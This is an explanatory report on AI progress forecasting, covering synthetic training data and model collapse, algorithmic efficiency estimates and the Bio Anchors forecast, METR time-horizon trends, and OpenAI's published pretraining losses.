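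In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) looked for the best share of rewritten text in training data, counting the compute spent on rewriting. The best share rose from under 10% in small runs to 32% at 10²² FLOP. They trained a 22-billion-parameter model on that mixture, and its loss was 7% lower than that of a model trained on human text alone. With a tenth of the rewriting model's training compute, it also predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than the rewriting model did, although the rewriting model was slightly better on average.

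The rewriter had trained on data that the new model had not, so some of the gain could have come from passing on that knowledge. Roberts and colleagues therefore ran another test with a rewriter of the same size as the new model, trained on the same 5 billion tokens. To learn to follow instructions, it had also trained on 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model. For a model with 3 billion parameters, repeating the human text made predictions worse after about three passes. Adding rewrites improved predictions at every compute budget tested, and the best share of rewrites rose to 71% at the largest budget. However, human text alone was still better for answering questions at the smaller budgets.

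At least one forecast of the limits of synthetic text has already proved too pessimistic. Qin and colleagues projected from models of up to 600 million parameters that paraphrases would stop helping above 7 billion parameters, according to Roberts and colleagues, but a 22-billion-parameter model still benefited from them.

The main worry about synthetic text is model collapse. If each model learns only from the previous model's output, rare facts and unusual phrasing appear a little less often in each generation, until they vanish and the output becomes uniform. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center found signs of AI writing on over a third of the pages added to the web after ChatGPT came out. Developers could therefore train on synthetic text without meaning to.

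Collapse is most severe when synthetic text replaces human text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that errors stay bounded if developers keep the original data and add synthetic text to it. Roberts and colleagues summarise a study by Kang and colleagues in which mixtures with about 30% rephrased text did best, while rephrased text alone did worse than human text. Where a program can check answers, as in mathematics, developers can also discard the model's mistakes before training on its output.

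Developers also still have the older web. Roberts and colleagues used only pages archived before 2023 to limit AI writing in their human text. This excludes new text, but some sources of new text are shrinking anyway. 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that monthly questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow fell from over 200,000 to under 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Losing such sources matters more for keeping models up to date than for the total amount of text available, because web text was growing only about 3% a year by Kim and colleagues' figures.

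### Other media, private text and reinforcement learning

Images and video could add a lot of training data. Epoch AI counts an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens, so an hour of video is about 108,000 tokens. Researchers know much less about how far this material improves a model's use of language. This is one reason Epoch AI's estimates of the largest training run that data would allow by 2030 differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

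Private text is plentiful but hard to use. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all of it would delay the limit by only about a year and a half, since datasets grow so quickly. Doing so would also violate users' privacy, and competing companies control different parts of the text.

Reinforcement learning replaces much of the training text with tasks. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes the successful approach more likely. The model can attempt the same problem thousands of times, so a developer can use a lot of compute without finding new documents. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 this way, without copying a stronger model's answers, and reported steady gains over many thousands of training steps.

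The method works best where a program can check the answer. In medicine or law, developers often need experts to write the tasks or define a good answer, and they now pay for this work. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) reports that Snorkel AI, which sells training data built with experts' help, tripled in value within a year to more than $3.5 billion.

Languages other than English face a tighter limit. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. If the same share applies to the 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, fewer than 7 trillion are Chinese before filtering. At 20 tokens per parameter, that would support a training run of about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than GPT-4 used. Chinese developers also train on other languages, though.

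### A limit on text or a limit on progress?

The 2022 forecast failed, because by 2025 datasets had grown to more than three times its estimate of how much good text existed. The 2024 forecast can't be judged yet, because its range runs to 2032. Leading developers no longer publish dataset sizes, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to running out. If Anthropic's Mythos 5 used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, all of it to train on text, it would have needed about 66 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or about 210 trillion at 200. Any compute used for reinforcement learning would lower both figures.

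The largest entry in Epoch AI's list, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, is probably unreliable. OpenAI did not publish the figure, which is close to the estimate one gets by assuming that all of the model's estimated training compute was used for text. That assumption would overstate the dataset's size if much of the compute was used for reinforcement learning.

Dataset size is also becoming a poor measure of how much human writing is left. Our World in Data (2026) explains that Epoch AI's figures count each data point once, however often a model trains on it. But those data points can include synthetic text, and Alibaba reports adding text written by its earlier models to Qwen3's training data. A future dataset could therefore exceed 300 trillion tokens while much of the public web remained unused.

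Some developers say that text is scarce. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data". Yet the slowdown described as possible in the 2022 paper did not happen. Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster around the time developers expanded reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer before answering. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, possibly because models get few attempts and no outside tools on that test. Even pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026, according to the evaluation group METR's analysis of OpenAI's data.

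This doesn't rule out an effect from scarcity, because nobody knows how good models would be with unlimited human text. Spending is a rough test of whether data is the bottleneck. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that developers spent far more on compute than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. In 2026 Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, so about a month's spending would have matched the market value of Snorkel AI, a data supplier. Snorkel is only one supplier, but a company that lacked data more than chips would presumably spend a larger share of its money on data.

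## How well was the growth of algorithmic efficiency forecast?

Algorithmic efficiency has grown much faster than Ajeya Cotra assumed in the best-known forecast. In 2020 she expected it to grow by about 20% to 40% a year, but most later estimates put the growth at 2.5x to 3x a year, a doubling every eight or nine months. Her lower growth rate made her forecast of when AI might transform the economy years later than it would otherwise have been. However, researchers measure efficiency much less precisely than training compute, and they disagree about how much of the growth came from new ideas.

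### Measuring efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute older and newer methods need to reach the same performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in 2020. They rebuilt six leading open-source models released between 2012 and 2019 and recorded the compute needed to train each to AlexNet's 2012 accuracy. The 2019 model, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Across the six models, the compute required halved about every 16 months.

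This method is simple, but it measures only how much less compute newer methods need to reach AlexNet's 2012 accuracy. Developers designed the later models to beat AlexNet, not to match it with less compute. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted a formula to the results of more than 100 image-recognition models, which let them compare methods at many levels of accuracy. According to Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, they found that efficiency grew by 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5x) a year, doubling every nine months. The lower end of their 80% interval is 1.75x a year, close to Hernandez and Brown's rate.

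Ho and colleagues took a similar approach to language models, starting from the formula that relates pretraining loss to parameters and tokens. They let each parameter and each token count for more every year and estimated the yearly increase that best fitted the models' results. That gave their doubling time of 8.4 months.

Two papers from 2025 measure efficiency by what models can do instead of how well they predict text. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that efficiency grew about 3.5x a year, based on the length of tasks that two families of models can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on a single scale of capability. Among the 12 models in one band of that scale, the compute needed to reach that level of capability fell fivefold each year.

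| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7x | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy at image recognition | 2.5x | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Prediction of text | 2.7x (1.8x to 6.3x) | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks completed | 3.5x | 6.6 months |
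| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, one band | Capability across many tests | 5x | 5.2 months |

The estimates based on capability are probably higher partly because they include gains from better post-training, which can make a model much more useful without improving its predictions of text. The capability-based estimates are also noisy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Methods don't become five times as efficient in a month, and the gap arose because the two companies trained their models differently.

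### Do the gains depend on scale?

Most of these estimates assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues dispute this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). On their reading of Ho and colleagues' estimate, methods had become 22,000 times as efficient in about a decade. But when Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations from that period on small models, and added published estimates for others, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute.

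Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives examples of both kinds of innovation. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range, sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still widely used. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text, helps small models little but large ones a great deal.

Innovations that save more compute at larger scales can make efficiency appear to grow steadily even when nobody is inventing anything. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for a small training run by a factor of two, and that factor doubles with every tenfold increase in the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1x a year for the compute of notable models, which is about tenfold every 20 months. If developers scaled up their training runs at that rate, the measured efficiency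 of that one method would double about every 20 months.

A forecaster who multiplies a compute trend by an efficiency trend partly relies on compute growth twice, because measured efficiency would also grow more slowly if compute did.

Slower growth in compute could also hold back the research itself. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a standard economic model of ideas, in which A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute available for experiments, and β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find:

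growth rate of A ∝ E / A^β

For efficiency to keep growing at a constant rate, E must grow as fast as A^β. If the growth rate of experimental compute halves, the growth rate of efficiency eventually halves too. The model assumes that compute limits progress and the number of researchers does not, so it excludes the possibility of AI systems doing research and speeding up progress without more chips.

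### How Bio Anchors worked

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors* (2022), the calculation starts from an estimate by Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Cotra took 10¹⁵ as typical and assumed that an AI would need ten times as many to do the same work.

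The harder step was to estimate the compute needed to train such an AI with 2020 methods. Cotra used six reference points, or anchors. Three applied the scaling behaviour of existing neural networks to a model the size of a brain. They differed in how long the model must act before it gets feedback, from minutes to years, since training takes more compute when feedback is slower. The other three were the computation a brain does while a person grows up, the computation done by all animal brains during evolution, and a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

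| Anchor | Compute needed in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight | Efficiency doubles every | Most it can improve by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100x |
| Neural network, fast feedback | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100x |
| Neural network, medium feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000x |
| Neural network, slow feedback | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000x |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000x |
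| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000x |

The requirement then falls each year as algorithms improve, while the compute a developer can afford rises. Cotra calculated the affordable amount from her forecasts of prices and spending, with spending on the largest training run reaching up to 1% of GDP. Transformative AI becomes affordable when the two amounts meet. After weighting the anchors, she estimated a 10% chance that this would happen by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

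Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown for the efficiency trend. She also knew of their finding that commercial software for one kind of optimisation problem had doubled in speed every 13 months for two decades on unchanged hardware. An older study by Katja Grace covered six other areas of computing, and Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's advisers, took it to imply doubling times of 13 to 36 months.

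Cotra then chose slower rates than this evidence suggested, for reasons that Alexander quotes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The studies covered narrow problems with clear scores that many researchers were trying to improve directly. Nobody could directly improve the efficiency of transformative AI, because nobody had built it, so progress would have to carry over from other tasks. Transformative AI might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment, and that she had spent less time on efficiency than on any other main part of the model.

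Her limits on total progress mattered too. If efficiency grows 3x a year, a 100-fold gain takes a little over four years and a 1,000-fold gain a little over six. At that pace, efficiency gains would reach her limits for this century by about the end of 2026 for four of the six anchors, which together carry 65% of the weight.

### The report card

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy built on Cotra's work in his 2023 Takeoff Speeds model, which added a feedback loop in which AI attracts investment and speeds up its own progress as it automates more of the economy, including AI research. In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), John Crox compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. The model had effective compute growing about 2.5x a year, but the measured growth was about 12x.

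Alexander used Crox's work to grade Cotra as well. He concluded that both forecasters were close on spending and the price of compute, ignored the growing length of training runs, and greatly underestimated the growth of efficiency, which was 200% a year rather than the 30% they expected.

By Alexander's figures, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 230 over five years. The 3.6x forecast is doubtful, however, because Alexander gives the same number for the measured growth of physical compute, and multiplies it by the threefold gain in efficiency to get 10.7x. Crox's figures for Davidson's model, 2.5x forecast and 12x actual, differ by a factor of about 2,500 after five years. The error in efficiency alone, 1.3x forecast and 3x actual, compounds to a factor of 65 over the same period.

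Crox's post also suggests that Davidson's model made a second large error, in physical compute. The model's settings imply that efficiency grew about 1.24x a year, which leaves about 2x a year for physical compute, whereas Epoch AI had measured 4x to 5x. On a log scale, compute therefore accounts for nearly half of the shortfall. Cotra's forecast is a better example of one ruined by a single bad input, since she overestimated, rather than underestimated, spending on the largest runs in the early 2020s.

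### How far do better inputs move the date?

Davidson's model originally put full automation of the economy at around 2040. When Crox replaced its growth rates with Epoch AI's, the date moved to late 2034. Lowering the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP moved the date to 2032 on its own, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox then sketched three scenarios, two of which assumed that growth would slow down. Their dates ranged from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030.

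Alexander writes that Crox got 2030 by putting Epoch's numbers into the model, but the growth rates account for only about half of the change. The rest depends on Crox's much weaker estimate that the best models of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He says this number is hard to ground in data and gives 1% to 10% as a plausible range. He also used Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute.

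A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate of efficiency alone affects Cotra's forecast. Her most heavily weighted anchor requires 100 billion times as much compute as GPT-3 used in 2020. If physical compute grows 3.6x a year and efficiency 1.3x, effective compute grows by that factor in about 16 years. If efficiency grows 3x, it takes about 11. The difference would be larger in Cotra's model because she expected growth in spending to slow after 2025, which would make efficiency a larger share of total growth.

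The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is a better test of her judgement than the 2052 date, because researchers have since measured it. Nobody can yet say how wrong the 2052 date is, because it hasn't arrived and the event she forecast is hard to define. When Alexander calls the date implausible, he is comparing it with newer forecasts.

### What the critics got right

Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the evaluation group Apollo Research, criticised this input in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. He assumed that efficiency would double every 1.3 to 1.6 years instead of every 2 to 3.5, and his version of the model gave a median of 2036, 16 years earlier than the original. The faster efficiency trend explains only part of that change, because he also cut the compute an AI would need relative to a brain by a factor of about 30 and shifted weight between the anchors.

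Hobbhahn was right about the direction, but his doubling time of 16 to 19 months was essentially Hernandez and Brown's rate without Cotra's adjustment. That rate was still only about half of Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate. By December 2023 he had moved his median to 2030 or earlier.

His other objection has held up well. He argued that the model's range of dates was too narrow because it used fixed values for the growth of efficiency and the fall in prices. Cotra spread her uncertainty across anchors that differ by 13 orders of magnitude, but allowed for hardly any uncertainty in the growth rates, where small differences compound every year. According to Alexander, her model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

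Cotra published a spreadsheet that let readers change the inputs, and Alexander tried it in 2022. He restored Hernandez and Brown's rate for efficiency, but he also slowed the fall in prices, cut maximum spending by 90%, lowered economic growth and changed the weights. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes "don't really do much". Faster efficiency growth made the date earlier but most of the other changes made it later, so the combined result doesn't show how much efficiency mattered, which he could have found by changing one input at a time.

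The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model depended on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. This assumption has mattered little so far, because developers have got most of their additional compute by spending more. Nostalgebraist also mentioned in passing that the efficiency forecast was based on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". Alexander now thinks this remark identified the model's main weakness.

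Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method altogether. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argued that the hardware needed for human-level AI depends on how much people know about building it. Forecasting the date would require a graph of that knowledge over time and another of how much hardware each level of knowledge requires, and neither exists. The brain is a single data point about how much hardware evolution needed, and evolution's methods are very unlike those of engineers. His main example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated the brain's computing power in the 1980s and predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match it.

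Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that much of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report does not make. He still considered the model one of the most useful guides to when transformative AI might arrive.

Yudkowsky also expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant, and people disagree about whether that has happened. Alexander thinks it hasn't, because the scaling of deep learning has continued fairly smoothly. He gives Yudkowsky credit for the weaker claim that either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something better before the 2050s. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* replies that letting models reason for longer before they answer was the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, because it improved them without the usual increase in training compute. A commenter there objects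 that this gain is limited, because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

The same post also argues against the method more generally. Multiplying rough guesses can work well because some of the errors cancel. Five guesses that are each off by a factor of two typically give an answer that is off by a factor of about five. But every guess has to be reasonably close, and nobody can check whether the amount of computation in all of evolution is close to anything relevant. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors balance out and that using only the most plausible one gives almost the same date, which would mean the extreme anchors did little except widen the forecast's range.

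Yudkowsky's point about the missing graphs is strongest against Cotra's anchors. Researchers can measure how quickly the compute needed for a known task falls, which gives them part of his second graph, but not how much compute is needed for something no model has done. Cotra could have used better efficiency data to correct the slope of her line, but not to decide where it should start.

### The wrong task or the wrong adjustment?

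Cotra extrapolated from a measured trend that was slower than those researchers found later, and she then slowed it further. If the true rate is 3x a year, starting from Hernandez and Brown's 1.7x accounts for about two-thirds of the total error on a log scale, and reducing that to about 1.3x accounts for the rest. Over five years, starting from 1.7x would make the forecast too low by a factor of about 18, and the reduction to 1.3x would make it too low by a further factor of 3.6.

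Alexander blames the choice of task. He says that measured progress varies about tenfold with a task's difficulty, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find, while advancing the frontier of AI is a hard one with many. Erdil and Besiroglu also studied image recognition and found a doubling time of nine months, so the difference between images and text doesn't explain the discrepancy. The result seems to depend on whether one measures the compute needed to reach an old standard or progress across the whole range of performance.

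In 2020, Cotra knew of only two systematic studies, and Erdil and Besiroglu's did not come out until 2022. With so little evidence, she would have done better to use a wide range of growth rates. Her reasons for expecting slower progress were sensible, but it was equally sensible to expect faster progress, because a difficult new problem has more easy improvements left.

A commenter on *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* suggests that institutions like Open Philanthropy tend to produce reports whose conclusions don't shock anyone. If that happened here, it would have affected the adjustment more than the choice of data, since almost no other data was available. Cotra gave her reasons for the adjustment openly, but we can't tell from the numbers whether she would have accepted the same reasons if they had supported an earlier date.

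The later estimates don't quite test those reasons either. Image recognition accuracy and text prediction are also clear scores that researchers try to improve directly, so efficiency could have grown 3x a year on them but more slowly for transformative AI. The estimates based on broader capability are the best evidence against this because they show faster growth, but they also depend on tests that developers can aim for.

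The size of Cotra's underestimate is therefore less certain than a comparison of 30% with 200% suggests. After five years, a forecast of 1.3x annual growth would be too low by a factor of about 5 at the slow end of Ho and colleagues' 95% interval, and about 2,800 at the fast end. Her forecast was too low across the whole interval, but the interval assumes that efficiency grows with time and not with scale.

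If Gundlach and colleagues are right, methods for small models improved by less than 100-fold in about a decade, or under 1.6x a year, which is close to what Cotra assumed. Her forecast would still be too low, because it concerned enormous training runs, where the gains that depend on scale are largest. For anyone using 3x a year today, part of that growth would be a result of the rapid growth in compute, and would fade if limits on chips, power or money slowed the growth in compute.

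## Can forecasters tell when an AI trend has changed speed?

Forecasters usually need a year or two of new data to confirm that a trend has changed speed. There is now good evidence that AI began improving faster at programming and mathematics in 2024. The evidence for another speed-up in early 2026 is weaker, because that speed-up is clear in only one measure, OpenAI's pretraining loss.

### The old rate, the new rate or a mixture

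When several new models beat a trend line, a forecaster can treat them as random variation and keep the old growth rate, switch to a faster one, or choose a rate in between. The best-known example is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI model completes half the time. In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put its doubling time at about seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives shorter doubling times for newer models. The table extends each rate for two years from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025.

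| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Implied horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x | 250 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17x | 1,600 hours |

A person works about 170 hours a month, so these forecasts range from less than two weeks of work to more than nine months.

Telling a doubling time of 196 days from one of 131 days can take more than a year of data. The two correspond to 1.9 and 2.8 doublings a year. Suppose a leading model comes out every two months and typically lands within a factor of 1.5 of the trend. After a year, the forecaster has six points, and the standard error of the fitted growth rate is about 0.7 doublings a year, almost as large as the gap between the two rates. After two years and twelve models, the standard error falls below 0.3, small enough to tell them apart clearly.

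Detecting a change in speed takes longer in practice, because forecasters look at the data before deciding where the trend changed. A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, and a forecaster who can put the bend anywhere will often see a change where there is only noise.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR tests models on self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each model then makes six attempts at each task. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR fits a curve to the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person t minutes:

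log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

The left side is zero when p is one half, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. It measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model works. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the people METR times are new to each task, like a freelancer or a recent hire, so someone who already knew the project would probably finish sooner.

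METR's measurements are least reliable for long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version of its test suite take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 therefore runs from 170 to 729 minutes. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The best models fail so few of the tasks that METR can't tell a model slightly above 16 hours from one far above.

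Forecasters therefore lost their most familiar measure just as they were debating whether progress had sped up. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported further tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They used a METR Capability Index (MCI) as well as time horizons, and warned that the models' abilities were becoming harder to measure.

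### A faster trend or different tasks?

Some of the apparent acceleration came from changing the test. For models released since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days using its original tasks and 131 days using the January 2026 version, although most of the models were the same. The trend became steeper because the estimates for some older models fell (by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4) and those for some newer models rose (by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5). METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

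Errors in the human completion times affect the time horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the trend line shifts up or down but keeps its slope. If that factor grew with task length, the slope would change. This could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

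Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with the scale when they compared each task's estimated difficulty for AI with how long it took people. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but their result may explain part of the speed-up in 2024. By METR's figures, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 80 days. It then doubled about every 113 days, reaching 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5. This is what we would expect if models crossed an easy stretch of the scale in 2024, though three models are too few to be sure. A forecaster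 who extends the 89-day rate may be assuming that the easy stretch will continue.

All these tasks are also similar in kind. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and using graphical computer interfaces. METR found similar exponential trends there, but very different time horizons.

### Exponential or faster than exponential?

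Some forecasters expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the usual argument that once an AI can plan and correct its own mistakes well enough to finish tasks that take weeks, it should need few new skills for tasks that take months.

Growth with a steadily shrinking doubling time can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary exponential until late. Suppose the first doubling takes 131 days and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. Five doublings then take 536 days instead of 655. On day 536, the accelerating trend is ahead by a factor of less than two, which is within the confidence interval for a single model such as Claude Opus 4.5. But the doubling times never add up to more than 1,310 days, so the formula gives an infinite time horizon in about three and a half years. Nobody should take that date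 literally, but the two forecasts diverge widely well before it.

METR's 2025 paper compared how well an exponential, a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date) fitted data from models released up to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR rejected the logistic curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing.

Epoch AI ran a stricter test in April 2026, with eight curves and four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured the error of its forecasts for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. It used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line meant exponential growth and a curve that bent upward meant faster-than-exponential growth.

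A single straight line did worse than faster curves on three of the measures: the time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Two straight lines gave the best forecasts on those measures, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher, and their line rose two to three times as fast.

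Several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. Its test supports the claim that progress sped up, but doesn't show whether it then settled at a faster, steady pace or is still accelerating. The three measures also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and developers can train models directly on the results. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

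### One speed-up or two?

The trend for the best available model can change speed when the lead passes from one company to another. The blogger Nostalgebraist separates ECI scores by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, which put it in the lead. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, and it then took the lead. The frontier is not improving four times as fast as before 2024, as it would be if its own rate had doubled both times. Nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speed-ups.

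Others attribute the later speed-up to AI agents helping to build their successors. Forecasts depend on which explanation is right, because gains from scaling up reinforcement learning could level off, while gains from AI-assisted research should grow as the agents improve.

METR has seen more of the evidence than other outsiders, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

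The capability chart that METR could publish can also be read in more than one way. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post, redraws it with different trend lines. Anthropic's scores fit a steady trend that suddenly became steeper, but they also fit a single large jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. According to dprkay, METR's analysis rules out a jump alone, but not a jump combined with a smaller change in slope.

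A jump brings every later milestone forward by the same number of months, while a steeper slope brings distant milestones forward by more than near ones. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the Mythos jump may be temporary. According to leaked information, the model belongs to a new tier above Anthropic's Opus models. If it used more compute than the company's trend implied, later models might improve more slowly until compute returned to trend.

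Whether a model appears to beat the trend can depend on the success rate used. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend line for tasks that models complete half the time, as Todd observes, but on or just below it for tasks they complete 80% of the time.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist made another measure available by publishing the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki hoped that developers would use the measure to agree on shared safety limits. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is calculated from the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a test text. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, so a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half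 would have a loss of 0.69.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the results. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit, so the steeper line doesn't depend on it.

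The speed-up is surprising because, under the usual formula for loss, each tenfold increase in compute should reduce loss by less than the one before. If compute grows steadily, loss should therefore fall more and more slowly.

The factor of seven is less certain than the speed-up itself. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR's estimates range from about four to ten depending on how it fits the trend. Because the old slope was close to zero, a small error in it changes the ratio a lot. If the loss had been falling by 0.044 a year before 2026, the new slope would be only 3.5 times as steep.

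The old slope might be too flat. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text into tokens. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, and the later models would look worse than they were.

The other reason is GPT-4.5, which had about the same loss in early 2025 as GPT-5.5 had in 2026. OpenAI had already reached that level before it returned to smaller training runs for GPT-5. A line through all the models makes this look like a lack of progress, although it was partly a choice about where to use compute.

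### Four explanations for the break

In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum user argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming together, and the model dates from about March 2026, close to the break in the trend. On this account, OpenAI applied the accumulated improvements all at once and then used computing power it couldn't exploit before. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, only that any other explanation should have to be more convincing.

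Better training methods could also have lowered the loss without any backlog, and AI agents could have helped to find them. The early date is some evidence against agents being the main cause, since OpenAI must have designed the first of the improved models in 2025, when agents were much weaker. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

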